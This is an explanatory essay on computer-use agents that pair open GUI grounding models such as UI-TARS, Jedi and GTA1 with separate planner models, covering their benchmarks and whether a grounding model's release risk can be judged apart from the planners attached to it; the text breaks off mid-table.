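# Open GUI grounding models combined with separate planners: how the agents work and whether the release risk can be assessed apart

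## What grounding models and planners are, and what separate assessment would claim

A graphical user interface (GUI) is the set of windows, menus, buttons and icons through which most people operate a computer. A computer-use agent is a program in which a language model operates that interface on someone's behalf. The model receives a picture of the screen and returns mouse and keyboard actions. In some agents, a single model does all of this. Others, such as Agent S2 and GTA1, divide the job between a planner, which is a language model that decides what to do next, and a specialised grounding model, which works out where on the screen to click. Anyone can download the grounding models in these agents, while the planner is usually a different and stronger model.

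The division between grounding models and planners matters to anyone deciding whether a new grounding model is safe to publish. They could test the model alone, or they could assess what it makes possible with the planners that strangers will attach to it, which is much more work. Testing the model alone is enough only if several claims about grounding models are true, and judging those claims requires knowing roughly how the agents work.

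### Operating a computer from pictures

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a widely used test of computer-use agents, describes the basic loop. The model gets an instruction in ordinary language and a screenshot, and answers with a line of code such as `click(300, 540)`, which clicks 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top. Other commands type text, scroll, drag or press key combinations. A program runs the line, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. The loop ends when the model outputs DONE, or FAIL if the task looks impossible, or when the agent reaches its step limit (15 in the original experiments).

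Many applications also expose an accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on the screen, from which a model can read their positions. But support for the tree varies from program to program, while a screenshot works with any application. Xie, Zhang and colleagues also found that a full tree usually runs to over a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so they had to filter it heavily.

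A model that works only from a screenshot has to turn "the Settings button" into pixel coordinates, which is a different skill from knowing that Settings is the right button. For example, *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials* (2026) reprints a web tutorial for changing the default search engine in Chrome: open Chrome, choose More at the top right, then Settings, then Search engine, then Change, and pick the new one. A model whose training text includes pages like this can recite the steps. But the steps can't give pixel positions, because those change with window size, screen resolution and browser version.

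Xie, Zhang and colleagues publish a log of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, attempting this task with Bing as the new search engine. The plan starts correctly, with More and then Settings. The model clicks at (1280, 50), noting in a code comment that the coordinates are approximate, and then clicks 150 pixels further down, where Settings should be. When that fails, it tries 50 pixels to the left of a nearby "Finish update" button and opens a panel for customising Chrome. Later it types the address of the search-engine settings page, which is a sound approach, but then presses the Tab key ten times, guessing that this will reach Bing, and ends up editing the entry for a different search engine.

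The same authors sampled 550 failed runs and found inaccurate clicks in more than three quarters of them, even though comments in the code laid out detailed and accurate steps. The misclicks may not have caused the failures, and the models dated from 2023 and early 2024. Still, the pattern helps explain the appeal of using a separate model for clicking.

### The vocabulary, on one task

The survey *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning, which breaks a task into steps and adjusts them as the screen changes, from grounding, which turns a step into something the computer can execute. Grounding in this sense includes the text to type as well as the place to click. For the models discussed here, it is more useful to define *GUI grounding* narrowly, as turning a description of an on-screen target into the coordinates where an action should land. *Holo1.5* (2025), H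 Company's announcement of one such model, also calls this "UI element localization."

In the search engine example, the *planner* is the language model that reads the task ("make Bing my default") and the screen, decides the next action and describes its target in words, such as "the three-dot More button at the top right". The *grounding model*, a model trained mainly to do GUI grounding, receives the screenshot and that description and returns a pair of coordinates, and a program clicks there. Chrome opens a menu, and the planner gets the new screenshot and describes the next target, "the Settings entry in the open menu". This repeats until Bing is the default. The grounding model handles one step at a time, and in the simplest version of the set-up it never receives the task itself. Steps that need only the keyboard, such as typing an address, don't use the grounding model.

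A *composite agent* is a planner and a separate grounding model joined by a program. In a *native agent*, one model both plans and produces the coordinates. The website for XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* benchmark uses a slightly wider term, "agentic framework", for any structured workflow built from one or more models. It gives a GPT-family planner with a specialised grounder as the common case.

A model has *open weights* if anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. The developer cannot recall them afterwards, because downloaded copies keep working.

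### How the benchmarks score tasks and clicks

OSWorld contains 369 desktop tasks on Ubuntu, though some groups leave out the eight that need Google Drive and use 361. Each task has a prepared starting state and its own checking script. When the agent stops, the script compares the relevant part of the machine's final state with the expected result. In one example from OSWorld's documentation, the task is to save a web page as a PDF, and the script compares the agent's file with a PDF made from the same address. A full match scores 1, a partial match can score a fraction, and anything else scores 0. Thirty of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent scores on these by outputting FAIL. An agent's *success rate* is the share of whole tasks it completes within a stated step limit.

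The script checks only the end state, so an agent can complete a task by any method. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the tasks one by one and found that about 15% need only a terminal (a window for typed commands), and that in a further 30% or so, typed commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. A good OSWorld score therefore partly reflects coding ability. Epoch AI also judged about 10% of the tasks to have errors serious enough to invalidate them.

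Scores are even harder to compare over time. In July 2025 the maintainers replaced OSWorld with a corrected edition, OSWorld-Verified, after working through more than 300 reported problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) says the repairs were mostly to the checking scripts, with tasks reworded only where necessary. Epoch AI says the update changed most of the task instructions, and that about another 10% have changed since. On either account, scores from before and after July 2025 are not directly comparable. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is a different test. Epoch AI describes 108 long tasks that take a skilled human a median of roughly 1.6 hours, with many weighted checkpoints per task.

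In a grounding test, each item is a screenshot, a short instruction and a box that an annotator has drawn around the target. The model returns a point, which is correct if it falls inside the box. *Grounding accuracy* is the share of items the model gets right. A miss by one pixel counts the same as a miss by half a screen.

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to professional software. If a model returns a box instead of a point, the test uses the centre of the box. People with at least five years' experience of programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB captured their own screens at work and marked targets on them. The test has 1,581 items, drawn from 23 applications and from the operating systems themselves. The targets take up 0.07% of the screen on average, compared with 2.01% in the older ScreenSpot test. On a screen of 3840 by 2160 pixels, 0.07% is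 a patch roughly 76 pixels square. OS-Atlas-7B, the best model at launch, hit 28.1% of the targets with text but only 4.0% of the icons without text.

*Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSWorld-G, a benchmark of 564 items taken from ordinary-sized screenshots recorded while earlier agents worked on OSWorld. Xie, Deng and colleagues object that ScreenSpot-Pro gets its difficulty from extreme resolutions that few people use. The objection is fair for office work but less so for engineers, whose real monitors Li and colleagues recorded. Every OSWorld-G item also has a reworded instruction that describes the target clearly enough to find without knowing the software. In a composite agent, the planner could supply that knowledge. In 54 items the target is not on the screen, as when the instruction is to open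 Firefox and there is no Firefox icon, and the model should decline. The benchmark calls this "refusal", which here means recognizing that the target is missing, not declining a harmful request. Xie, Deng and colleagues included over 2.6 million mismatched examples in their training data to teach refusal, but their model still rarely refused. Of the other models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did so at all.

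Small differences in accuracy per click can add up over a task, though no fixed formula converts grounding accuracy into success rate. According to the analysis that Epoch AI relies on, the median OSWorld task takes six actions. If all six were clicks and the agent had a flawless plan but no second tries, it would finish 53% of such tasks with 90% accuracy per click and 94% with 99% accuracy. Real agents differ from this example because they see a fresh screenshot after every action and can retry a missed click, and because many of their actions are keystrokes.

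### Grounding models released so far

The models from before 2025 have been superseded, though some still appear in later comparisons. Hu and colleagues date SeeClick to January 2024 and UGround and OS-Atlas to October 2024. All three drew mainly on web pages, whose code records what each element is and where it sits, so training examples took very little effort to make. SeeClick's developers also created the original ScreenSpot, which *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025) describes as 1,272 instructions on more than 600 screenshots from phones, websites and desktops. SeeClick reaches 55.1% and OS-Atlas-7B 85.1% on ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of that test. Li and colleagues measured 1.1% for SeeClick, 16.5% for UGround and 18.9% for OS-Atlas-7B on the much harder ScreenSpot-Pro.

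UI-TARS, a family of models from ByteDance, followed in 2025. Its developers relied on hand-annotated data, which they did not publish. UI-TARS is a native agent, but researchers also test it and build on it for its grounding alone. Its 7-billion-parameter version, UI-TARS-7B, scores 91.6% on ScreenSpot-v2. Scores around that level no longer distinguish good models, since even Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general open model with no special grounding training, gets 88.8%.

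Xie, Deng and colleagues trained Jedi on 4 million synthetic examples and published the model with its data and code. Training the 7B version from Qwen2.5-VL took about 30 hours on 64 Nvidia H100 chips. GTA1, from mid-2025, is the name of both a grounding model and the composite agent around it. Later that year H Company released Holo1.5 with open weights in three sizes up to 72 billion parameters. In the company's own measurements, it localized better than UI-TARS 1.5 on the standard tests.

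Once a grounding model's weights are released, people outside the original developer can train it further. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B to narrow in on a target step by step, using 18,500 selected examples, compared with about 10 million in UGround's training. The resulting model scored 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

### The argument for separate assessment

The *marginal risk* of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. A risk is *separable* if one can judge it from the grounding model's own properties, whatever planner someone attaches. The argument below, that the risk of releasing a grounding model is separable, is a reconstruction and may not match any developer's exact view.

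1. **A grounding model pursues no goal by itself.** Given a screenshot and the words "the Change button", it returns a point and stops. Nothing happens on any computer until something else supplies the step and carries out the click.
2. **Its contribution to an agent can be read from its own test scores.** Measuring grounding accuracy takes no planner. A developer can compare the new model with its predecessors before release and see how much better agents will click.
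3. **Refusal and monitoring belong to the planner.** The planner has the whole task in front of it and can decline; a company that serves the planner can log requests and close accounts. A click on Send looks the same in a birthday greeting and in a fraud, so the grounding model has nothing to go on.
4. **One more grounding model adds little to what is already available.** Whoever wants to build an agent can already download OS-Atlas, UI-TARS, Jedi or Holo1.5. The marginal risk comes only from the new model's lead over the best of these.
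5. **All this stays true after release.** The published weights do not change, so an assessment that was right on the first day remains right.

If all five premises hold, a developer can assess the grounding model alone and leave the planners to the people who make them. Under the first and third premises, the intentions and safeguards lie outside the grounding model. Under the second and fourth, what remains in the model is measurable and small. The fifth matters because a company that has published a model's weights cannot correct a mistaken assessment by changing or withdrawing the model, as it could if it ran the model only on its own servers. The argument covers only models that do grounding and little else. A native agent such as UI-TARS can carry out a whole task, so the first premise does not describe it, even if a given user wants it only to carry out clicks.

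### The argument against

On the opposing view, a component's danger depends on whether it supplies what the rest of the agent lacks. If a planner cannot work out how to change a search engine, more accurate clicking will not help it. In the GPT-4V run, however, the first steps were right but the clicks missed their targets. A good grounding model might make that planner's ability usable and let the agent finish the job. Testing the grounding model alone could not distinguish the two cases, because the model is the same in both.

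Someone who holds this view can grant much of the five premises and still reject the conclusion. A grounding model has no goal, but the person who attaches a planner does, and that person also chooses the planner. If safeguards sit in the planner, they are only as good as the planner a malicious user would choose, which may be an open-weight model with its refusals removed. A small lead in grounding accuracy may add little to most agents but a lot to one whose planner was failing because the grounding was not accurate enough. The grounding model's weights also stay fixed after release, while planners keep improving. The assessor therefore has to consider pairs of grounding models and planners, including planners that do not exist yet.

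Critics of separate assessment can cite an experiment by Li and colleagues. GPT-4o scored 0.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro when it had to produce the coordinates itself. When GPT-4o instead suggested which region of the screen to search and OS-Atlas-7B located the target, OS-Atlas-7B's accuracy rose from 18.9% to 48.1% with no further training. Defenders can reply that most of this gain did not require a planner. In the same paper, cropping the screenshot around OS-Atlas-7B's first guess and running the model again on the crop raised accuracy to 40.2%, so GPT-4o accounts for about eight points of the gain.

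## How a planner and a grounding model act as one agent

The first premise of the argument for separate assessment is that a grounding model pursues no goal by itself. Agent S2 and GTA1 are good test cases for this premise because their developers have published how the parts fit together and, for GTA1, the prompts.

### One task in Agent S2

Agent S2 comes from the company Simular. As Agashe, Wong and colleagues explain in *Agent S2* (2025), planning falls to two roles. A *Manager* breaks the user's task into subgoals, and a *Worker* takes one subgoal at a time and chooses the individual actions, such as a click or a key press. In the experiments, one general-purpose language model, for example Claude 3.7 Sonnet, filled both roles. When an action needs a place on the screen, the Worker sends it to one of three "grounding experts":

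| Expert | What does the work | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | UI-TARS-72B-DPO, a large version of UI-TARS | A screenshot and a description of a point | One pair of coordinates |
| Textual | Tesseract, a program that reads text in images | A screenshot and the first and last words of a passage | The coordinates where the passage starts and ends |
| Structural | UNO, a programming interface to office software | A list of spreadsheet cells and their new values | No coordinates; it writes the values into the cells |

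In one test task, a user finds the last paragraph of a document redundant and wants it struck through. The account below follows the published design but uses invented wording for the subgoals and descriptions.

The Manager receives the request and a screenshot, and writes a list of subgoals: select the last paragraph, apply strike-through, save the file. The Worker receives the first subgoal and the current screenshot. It picks `highlight_text_span` from thirteen available actions and fills in the words that open and close the paragraph. Tesseract, a text reader, finds those words in the screenshot and returns their positions, and the program selects everything between them. Agashe and colleagues use a text reader because visual grounding models still have trouble locating the exact edge of a word. In one run they illustrate, the agent first tried to select a paragraph with the visual expert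 and then switched to the textual expert.

Once the next screenshot shows the highlighted paragraph, the Worker ends the subgoal with SUCCESS and hands control back to the Manager. The Manager receives the original request, its old list and the latest screenshot, and rewrites the remaining subgoals. It does this after every subgoal, even when nothing has gone wrong. If the Worker needs the Format menu for the strike-through, it issues a `click` with a description of the menu entry, and UI-TARS returns the point to click. The cycle repeats until the Manager has no subgoals left.

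Replanning helps when the screen doesn't match the request. In another task, the user wanted to turn off "Dim screen when inactive" in the settings. No option had exactly that name, so the agent revised its plan and found the setting the user meant. UI-TARS could not have done this in its role as visual expert, because it never received the user's request.

"Grounding" hardly describes what the structural expert does. In one task, the agent has to add a Profit column to a spreadsheet by subtracting costs from sales for each week. The Worker can fill the whole column with a single `set_cell_values` action, without moving the mouse or using screen coordinates. Of the thirteen actions, only clicking, typing, scrolling and dragging take a description of an on-screen target. Even so, Agashe and colleagues report that their agent used the visual expert in every task.

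### What passes between the two models

The table below follows the click on the Format menu from the planner to the mouse. The coordinates are only examples.

| Stage | Data |
|---|---|
| The Worker writes | `click("the Format entry in the menu bar", 1, "left")` |
| UI-TARS receives | The screenshot and the phrase "the Format entry in the menu bar" |
| UI-TARS returns | `(150, 50)` |
| The program carries out | One left click at pixel (288, 54) |

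The numbers change at the end because UI-TARS-72B gives positions on a 1000 by 1000 grid, according to *Agent S*, Simular's page for its downloadable software. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the program has to multiply the first number by 1.92 and the second by 1.08.

Other developers use almost the same exchange. Simular's *GroundingModel* documents a programming library in which the exchange is a single function, `ground`, that takes an image and text and returns two numbers. The sample code in H Company's *Element localization* sends the model one message containing a screenshot and a target, with written reasoning switched off. The agent in UiPath's *Screen agent* uses UI-TARS-1.5 for grounding and also passes it the type of action.

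Much of what the planner decides never reaches the grounding model. In Agent S2, the program sets the number of clicks and the mouse button without passing either to the grounding model. When the action is typing, the grounding model gets a description of the text field and the program enters the text, so the description doesn't include the password or the body of the email. The grounding model normally doesn't receive the user's request or the record of earlier steps either, so when it locates the Send button at step ten, it has no record of locating the address field at step four.

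The grounding model's input can still reveal some of the user's purpose. The screenshot shows whatever is on the screen, including a half-written message, and the planner's phrase can add hints. GTA1's prompt instructs the planner to describe an element's appearance and function, and suggests adding the expected result of the click. A planner that followed this advice might write "the Send button, which will send the invoice to all 200 contacts". The grounding model would then receive a good part of the task, although its job would still be to return a point.

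The grounding model can also work first. Cua's *Composed Agents*, a documentation page from a maker of agent software, includes a set-up in which a model called Moondream3 labels the elements it detects in the screenshot, and the planner then chooses from the list of names. The grounding model therefore doesn't need a phrase describing the target.

In other systems, a general vision-language model, the kind used as a planner, does some of the grounding. *ScreenSpot-Pro*'s experiment with GPT-4o and OS-Atlas-7B worked this way, and *Generalist Scanner Meets Specialist Locator* (2025) takes the idea further. In the latter, the general model divides the screen into a grid and picks promising regions, a specialised grounding model proposes a point, and the general model checks the proposal. The specialised model still pursues no goal, but click accuracy now depends on both models, so testing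 the grounding model alone would not measure it.

### How GTA1 chooses an action

GTA1 comes from Salesforce AI Research and two universities. It borrows Agent S2's list of actions but has no Manager. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) starts from the problem that one bad step early in a task can ruin everything after it. A computer-use agent usually can't try out whole sequences of actions before committing to one, as a chess program can, because a click may send a message or permanently delete a file.

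They address this by spending more computation on each step. The planner, which is OpenAI's o3 or GPT-5 in the main experiments, receives the task, the history so far and the current screenshot. It proposes K different next actions, with K set to eight by default. A second call to a language model then acts as judge, comparing the proposals with the user's intent and the current screen and picking one. The judge can be the same model as the planner.

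The grounding model is used only after the judge has chosen an action, and only if that action needs coordinates. If the judge picks "click the blue button", the grounding model receives the proposal and the screenshot and returns a point. If the judge picks Ctrl+S, the program presses the keys directly. GTA1 prompts the planner to prefer keyboard shortcuts to clicks where possible, which reduces the grounding model's share of the steps. It also gives the planner the computer's password for steps that need administrator rights. The grounding model doesn't need the password because it only returns positions.

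GTA1's design therefore fits the first premise at least as well as Agent S2's. Raising K from one to eight gives the agent more proposals to choose from, but the grounding model still receives one at a time and plays no part in choosing it.

### How GTA1 learns to click

The grounding model's training is also relevant to whether it has goals of its own. Each training example consists of a screenshot, an instruction and a box around the target. Earlier grounding models mostly learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trained them to reproduce the exact centre of the box. Savarese and colleagues object that this penalises a click near the edge of a button, even though that click would work just as well.

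They use reinforcement learning instead, in a form called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each example, the model produces N answers, each a point $(x_n, y_n)$, with N set to eight. An answer earns a reward $r_n$ of 1 if the point falls inside the target's box $B$ and 0 if it misses:

$$r_n = \begin{cases} 1, & (x_n, y_n) \in B \\ 0, & (x_n, y_n) \notin B \end{cases}$$

This is the rule that grounding benchmarks use to score a click. The training program then compares each reward with the others for the same example, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The result is the normalised advantage:

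$$A_n = \frac{r_n - \bar{r}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}(r_m - \bar{r})^2}}, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} r_m$$

Suppose two of the eight answers hit the target. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each hit gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58. Training uses these advantages to make the hits more likely and the misses less likely, and a clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing their probabilities. If six of the eight had hit, each hit would get only about +0.58, so a success counts for more on a target the model usually misses. When all eight answers hit or all eight miss, their rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from them.

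Training would reward wrong clicks if an example's box were in the wrong place, so Savarese and colleagues first clean the data. They run OmniParser, a program that detects interface elements, on each screenshot and discard examples whose box doesn't overlap enough with any detected element. The training is small by the standards of language models, using 70,000 examples and taking about two days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips for the 7-billion-parameter version.

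The reward does not depend on what the click does. A point inside the Delete button gets a reward of 1, as does a point inside Cancel, provided the instruction asked for that button. There is also no check during training for whether a task succeeded. This supports the first premise, since the model is trained to hit targets but not to bring about a result on the computer.

Many earlier models trained with reinforcement learning had to write out their reasoning before giving the coordinates, a method their developers copied from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model for text problems. Savarese and colleagues drop this step. If the planner has already written "the Format entry in the menu bar", there is little left to reason about. In their tests, adding a reward for written reasoning lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 50.1% to 46.9% but raised it on ScreenSpot-v2 from 92.4% to 93.2%. They call the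 differences across benchmarks minimal and suspect unstable training, so the results are better evidence that reasoning is unnecessary for a single click than that it does harm.

GTA1 reports one exception, in which written reasoning did help. Another 7B model, trained for phone tasks, received the task's objective and the past steps along with the instruction. Written reasoning raised its success rate on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, from 39% to 44%. Reasoning became useful once the model had the goal to reason about. An agent's developer can give a grounding model that extra information simply by changing the prompt, so other agents don't have to copy GTA1's narrow exchange between planner and grounding model.

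### Agents that work without the division

Unlike a grounding model, a native agent decides on the next step itself, so there is no phrase to pass along. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for programmers, describes a loop in which one model starts with the user's task, receives each new screenshot and returns the actions. Both a grounding model and a native agent need an outside program to move the mouse.

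Other agents do part of their work by writing code. Agent S3, Simular's successor to Agent S2, can optionally run Python code and Bash commands on the user's machine. Simular recommends this for tasks such as editing spreadsheets, sorting files in bulk and changing system settings, but warns that the code runs with the user's permissions. An agent that renames a thousand files with a script doesn't have to find them on the screen, so a better grounding model wouldn't help with that step.

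Composite agents can therefore have abilities that don't depend on the grounding model. Someone assessing a grounding model would want to know which tasks depend on clicking, and this varies with the agent that uses the model.

### The same weights in two roles

UI-TARS is a hard case for the first premise. In Agent S2, UI-TARS-72B-DPO only finds points on the screen and pursues no goal. But Agashe and colleagues also list it as a competitor, because it can run whole tasks without Agent S2. On its own it completed 24.6% of OSWorld tasks within 50 steps, close to the 26.0% they list for Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

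The same model can carry out a whole task or only do the grounding, depending on the prompt and the surrounding program. Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud service, publishes a whole-task prompt for a hosted version of UI-TARS. With this prompt, the model receives the task, its action history and screenshots, and outputs the next action. ByteDance's *UI-TARS* has separate prompt templates for operating a computer, operating a phone and grounding alone. A user who has downloaded the weights can switch between these roles by changing the prompt.

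General-purpose models can fill the grounding role too. Agashe and colleagues tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Agent S2's visual expert, but smaller specialised models did better. Simular's library accepts Claude Opus as well as UI-TARS in this role. "Grounding model" can therefore describe a model's job inside an agent rather than the limits of its abilities.

GTA1's grounding models are harder to classify. They fit the definition of a grounding model, since Savarese and colleagues trained them to click. But the 7B version starts from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which completes 26.9% of OSWorld on its own within 100 steps, and the 32B version starts from OpenCUA-32B, another model for computer-use agents. The 32B version also keeps a whole-task prompt, which describes the model as a "GUI agent" that must perform a series of actions to complete a task, although the input that follows is a single step from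 the planner.

It is unclear how much of its earlier ability to plan GTA1 retains, because Savarese and colleagues report its task results only with o3 or GPT-5 as the planner. About 250 rounds of training on single clicks might have severely weakened that ability or left most of it intact.

Cua's *Grounding Models* states that GTA1 cannot plan tasks by itself, which is a stronger claim than the evidence allows. It reports that Cua's software raises an error if a user asks GTA1-7B to fill out and submit a form. The error occurs because Cua classifies GTA1-7B as a model that only produces coordinates, rather than as a whole-task agent. It doesn't show what the weights would do with a different prompt, and people who have downloaded the weights can run them without Cua's software.

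The first premise therefore holds for the grounding role but not for every model that fills it. To show that it holds for a particular model's weights, a developer would have to give the model whole tasks and show that it fails them under any reasonable prompt. That test needs no separate planner, so UI-TARS does not by itself refute the case for separate assessment. But given UI-TARS, an assessor should treat the released weights as a possible native agent, even if the developer expects people to use them only for clicking.

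### Joining two models in one line

Even where the premise holds, its importance for a release depends on how hard it is to supply the missing goal. Connecting two models used to take some programming, because each model has its own format for coordinates. DuPont (2025), in *Announcing Cua Agent framework 0.4 and Composite Agents*, complains that some models use fractions between 0 and 1, others count pixels, and others produce special location codes. The August 2025 release of Cua's software handled these conversions automatically. Users then had to write only the names of two models with a plus sign between them:

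```python
agent = ComputerAgent(
    "huggingface-local/HelloKKMe/GTA1-7B+openai/gpt-5",
    tools=[computer]
)
```

The grounding model is named first and the planner second. Replacing `openai/gpt-5` with another model's name pairs the same grounding model with a new planner, without further training. Cua accepts any planner that can read images and that its software can reach, whether a company hosts it or the user runs it locally. A separate function, `predict_click`, uses only the grounding model and returns coordinates for a phrase such as "find the submit button".

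DuPont points out that the planner need not be a computer-use model. GPT-4o was not designed to operate a computer, but pairing it with GTA1-7B lets it do so. In another of his examples, the planner is InternVL3.5-8B, an open model. Both it and GTA1-7B run on the user's own machine, so no company hosts either half of the agent.

The plus sign is a convenience specific to Cua's software and may not last. By June 2026, Cua described its software development kit as having no agent layer, so programmers had to supply their own control program. Simular's package for Agent S3 requires a few more settings than Cua's single line: the name and provider of each model, the address of the grounding model, and the width and height of its coordinate grid. In both cases, programmers choose the planner through configuration.

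Two models that are easy to connect may still work badly together. When DuPont announced the feature, Cua was still building a way to benchmark combinations and recommend good ones, so users could connect pairs that the company had not tested.

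## How much of an agent's success each part supplies

The second premise is that a developer can tell from a grounding model's own test scores how much it contributes to an agent's success. Researchers can test this by changing only one part of a composite agent and measuring how the share of whole tasks the agent completes changes.

Two properties matter here. A planner and a grounding model show *complementarity* if the pair achieves more than the parts' separate results would suggest, for example by beating the better of the two working alone. They show *additivity* if a better grounding model adds the same amount under every planner. If $S(P, G)$ is the success rate of planner $P$ with grounding model $G$, additivity means that

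$$S(P_1, G_2) - S(P_1, G_1) = S(P_2, G_2) - S(P_2, G_1)$$

The *interaction* is the amount by which the right side exceeds the left.

Complementarity alone would not rule out assessing the grounding model's release risk separately. If the gains were additive, a developer could measure the new model's gain with one convenient planner and expect the same gain with any other. Otherwise, the gain depends on the planner, which someone else will choose.

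### Adding a grounding model to a planner that clicks badly

Xie, Deng and colleagues report the most striking gain. GPT-4o completed 5.0% of OSWorld tasks by itself, and 27.0% when paired with Jedi-7B and given up to 100 steps per task. The researchers didn't use a specialised agent architecture, so that one couldn't explain the gain.

Part of the rise comes from the generous step limit. GPT-4o with Jedi-7B completed 22.7% of tasks within 15 steps and 25.0% within 50. Xie, Deng and colleagues give no step limit for the 5.0% GPT-4o completed alone, so the 15-step figure is the more cautious comparison. It still shows a gain of nearly 18 points. The result was similar on WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of 154 Windows tasks, where GPT-4o completed 9.4% alone, 30.2% with Jedi-7B within 15 steps, and 33.7% with Jedi-7B within 100.

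This is strong evidence that the two models complement each other. In this role, Jedi can't complete a task without a planner, yet adding it raised GPT-4o's score more than fourfold even at the shortest limit. GPT-4o could evidently plan many tasks that it couldn't click accurately enough to complete. Neither GPT-4o's score without Jedi nor Jedi's accuracy on single clicks would have shown this.

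However, the gain shrinks quickly once the grounding is decent. The 3B version of Jedi scores about three points lower than the 7B version on ScreenSpot-Pro (36.1% against 39.5%) and OSWorld-G (50.9% against 54.1%). With GPT-4o as the planner and a limit of 15 steps, the 3B version completed 22.4% of OSWorld tasks and the 7B version 22.7%. Scores varied by about the same 0.3 points when Xie, Deng and colleagues repeated the same experiment four times.

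### What Agent S2's lead consists of

Because UI-TARS can also run whole tasks, Agent S2 allows a comparison with both parts working alone. Agashe and colleagues report these success rates on the original OSWorld:

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's own computer use | 15.5% | 26.0% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO alone | 22.7% | 24.6% |
| Agent S2 with GPT-4o | 21.1% | 26.6% |
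| Agent S2 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 33.7% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.0% | 34.5% |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as planner, Agent S2 beat Claude's own computer use by 8.5 points at 50 steps and UI-TARS by 9.9. But Agent S2 differs from them not only in pairing a planner with separate grounding models, but also in the Manager's constant replanning, the text reader, the spreadsheet interface, and a store of web knowledge and past experience.

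Agashe and colleagues tested some of these additions on a sample of 65 OSWorld tasks. At 50 steps, replanning after every subgoal, instead of only after a failure, raised the success rate by 6.2 points. The mixture of three grounding experts raised it from 33.9% to 38.5%. In a sample this small, these gains amount to only four tasks and three tasks. But if these measurements are accurate, the two features could account for all of Agent S2's lead over Claude's computer use, so we can't infer from it how much UI-TARS contributed.

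The GPT-4o row shows that a pair does not always beat its parts. At 15 steps, Agent S2 with GPT-4o did no better than UI-TARS alone, despite its additional components. A weak planner may waste UI-TARS's own ability to plan by using it only for clicking.

Agashe and colleagues also tried several models in the role of visual expert, with a limit of 15 steps. In general, models with better grounding produced better agents. UI-TARS-7B-DPO and UGround-V1-7B, two small specialised models, did better in this role than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model overall. This supports the second premise, at least for how the models rank.

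When Agent S2's failures were sorted by cause, planning errors were the most common, whereas earlier work had blamed grounding for most failures. A grounding error here means that the coordinates don't match the planner's description. If the planner asks for the wrong button and UI-TARS locates it correctly, the error counts as a planning error. A better grounding model can't fix planning errors, so as grounding improves, there are fewer failures left for further improvements to fix.

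### Two planners crossed with two grounding models

A direct test of additivity needs every planner to work with every grounding model. Savarese and colleagues did this for two of each on OSWorld-Verified, with a limit of 100 steps:

| Grounding model | With o3 | With GPT-5 | Gain from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 53.1% | 61.0% | 7.9 |
| GTA1-32B | 55.4% | 63.4% | 8.0 |
| Gain from GTA1-32B | 2.3 | 2.4 | |

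The larger grounding model added 2.3 points under o3 and 2.4 under GPT-5, so the interaction is

$$(63.4 - 61.0) - (55.4 - 53.1) = 0.1$$

At face value, the effects of changing the planner and changing the grounding model are almost perfectly additive, which is the best evidence for the second premise. Changing the planner had over three times the effect of changing the grounding model, but it also changed GTA1's judge, because the same model served as both planner and judge.

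The trouble is that 360 or so tasks are far too few to establish an interaction of 0.1 points. If the tasks are a random sample, a success rate $s$ on $N$ tasks has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}}$$

A success rate of 58% on 360 tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The interaction combines four such rates, so its standard error is about 5.2 points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly −10 to +10. The average gain from the planner is 7.95 points, about three times its standard error of 2.6. The average gain from the grounding model is 2.35 points, which is smaller than its standard error.

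This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty, because all four agents attempted the same tasks, so the effect of an easy or hard set partly cancels out. Jedi's repeated runs give a rough idea of the remaining noise. At 100 steps, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If GTA1 varied as much, the interaction would still be uncertain by about 7 points either way, several times the whole gain from the larger grounding model. The table is compatible with additivity, but also with a much larger grounding gain under one planner than the other.

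The 63.4% score for GPT-5 with GTA1-32B is equally compatible with a different rule, in which the larger grounding model multiplies the success rate by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed number of points. Based on the other three results, the multiplicative rule predicts 63.6% and the additive rule predicts 63.3%. Their predictions differ noticeably only when the planners' success rates are further apart than those of o3 and GPT-5. For a planner that completes 20% of tasks with GTA1-7B, for instance, switching to GTA1-32B would add 2.3 points under the additive rule and 0.9 under the multiplicative rule.

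### Which click score to compare

On ScreenSpot-Pro, GTA1-7B scores 50.1% and GTA1-32B 63.6%. This 13.5-point gain in grounding accuracy is much larger than the gain on whole tasks, which is a little over two points. But OSWorld's tasks seldom require an agent to hit targets as small as those in ScreenSpot-Pro. On ScreenSpot-v2, the gain is only 2.8 points, but both models already score above 92% there.

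OSWorld-G should be a fairer guide, since its screenshots come from OSWorld itself. But the answer there depends on who writes the instructions:

| Instructions in OSWorld-G | GTA1-7B | GTA1-32B | Gain from GTA1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
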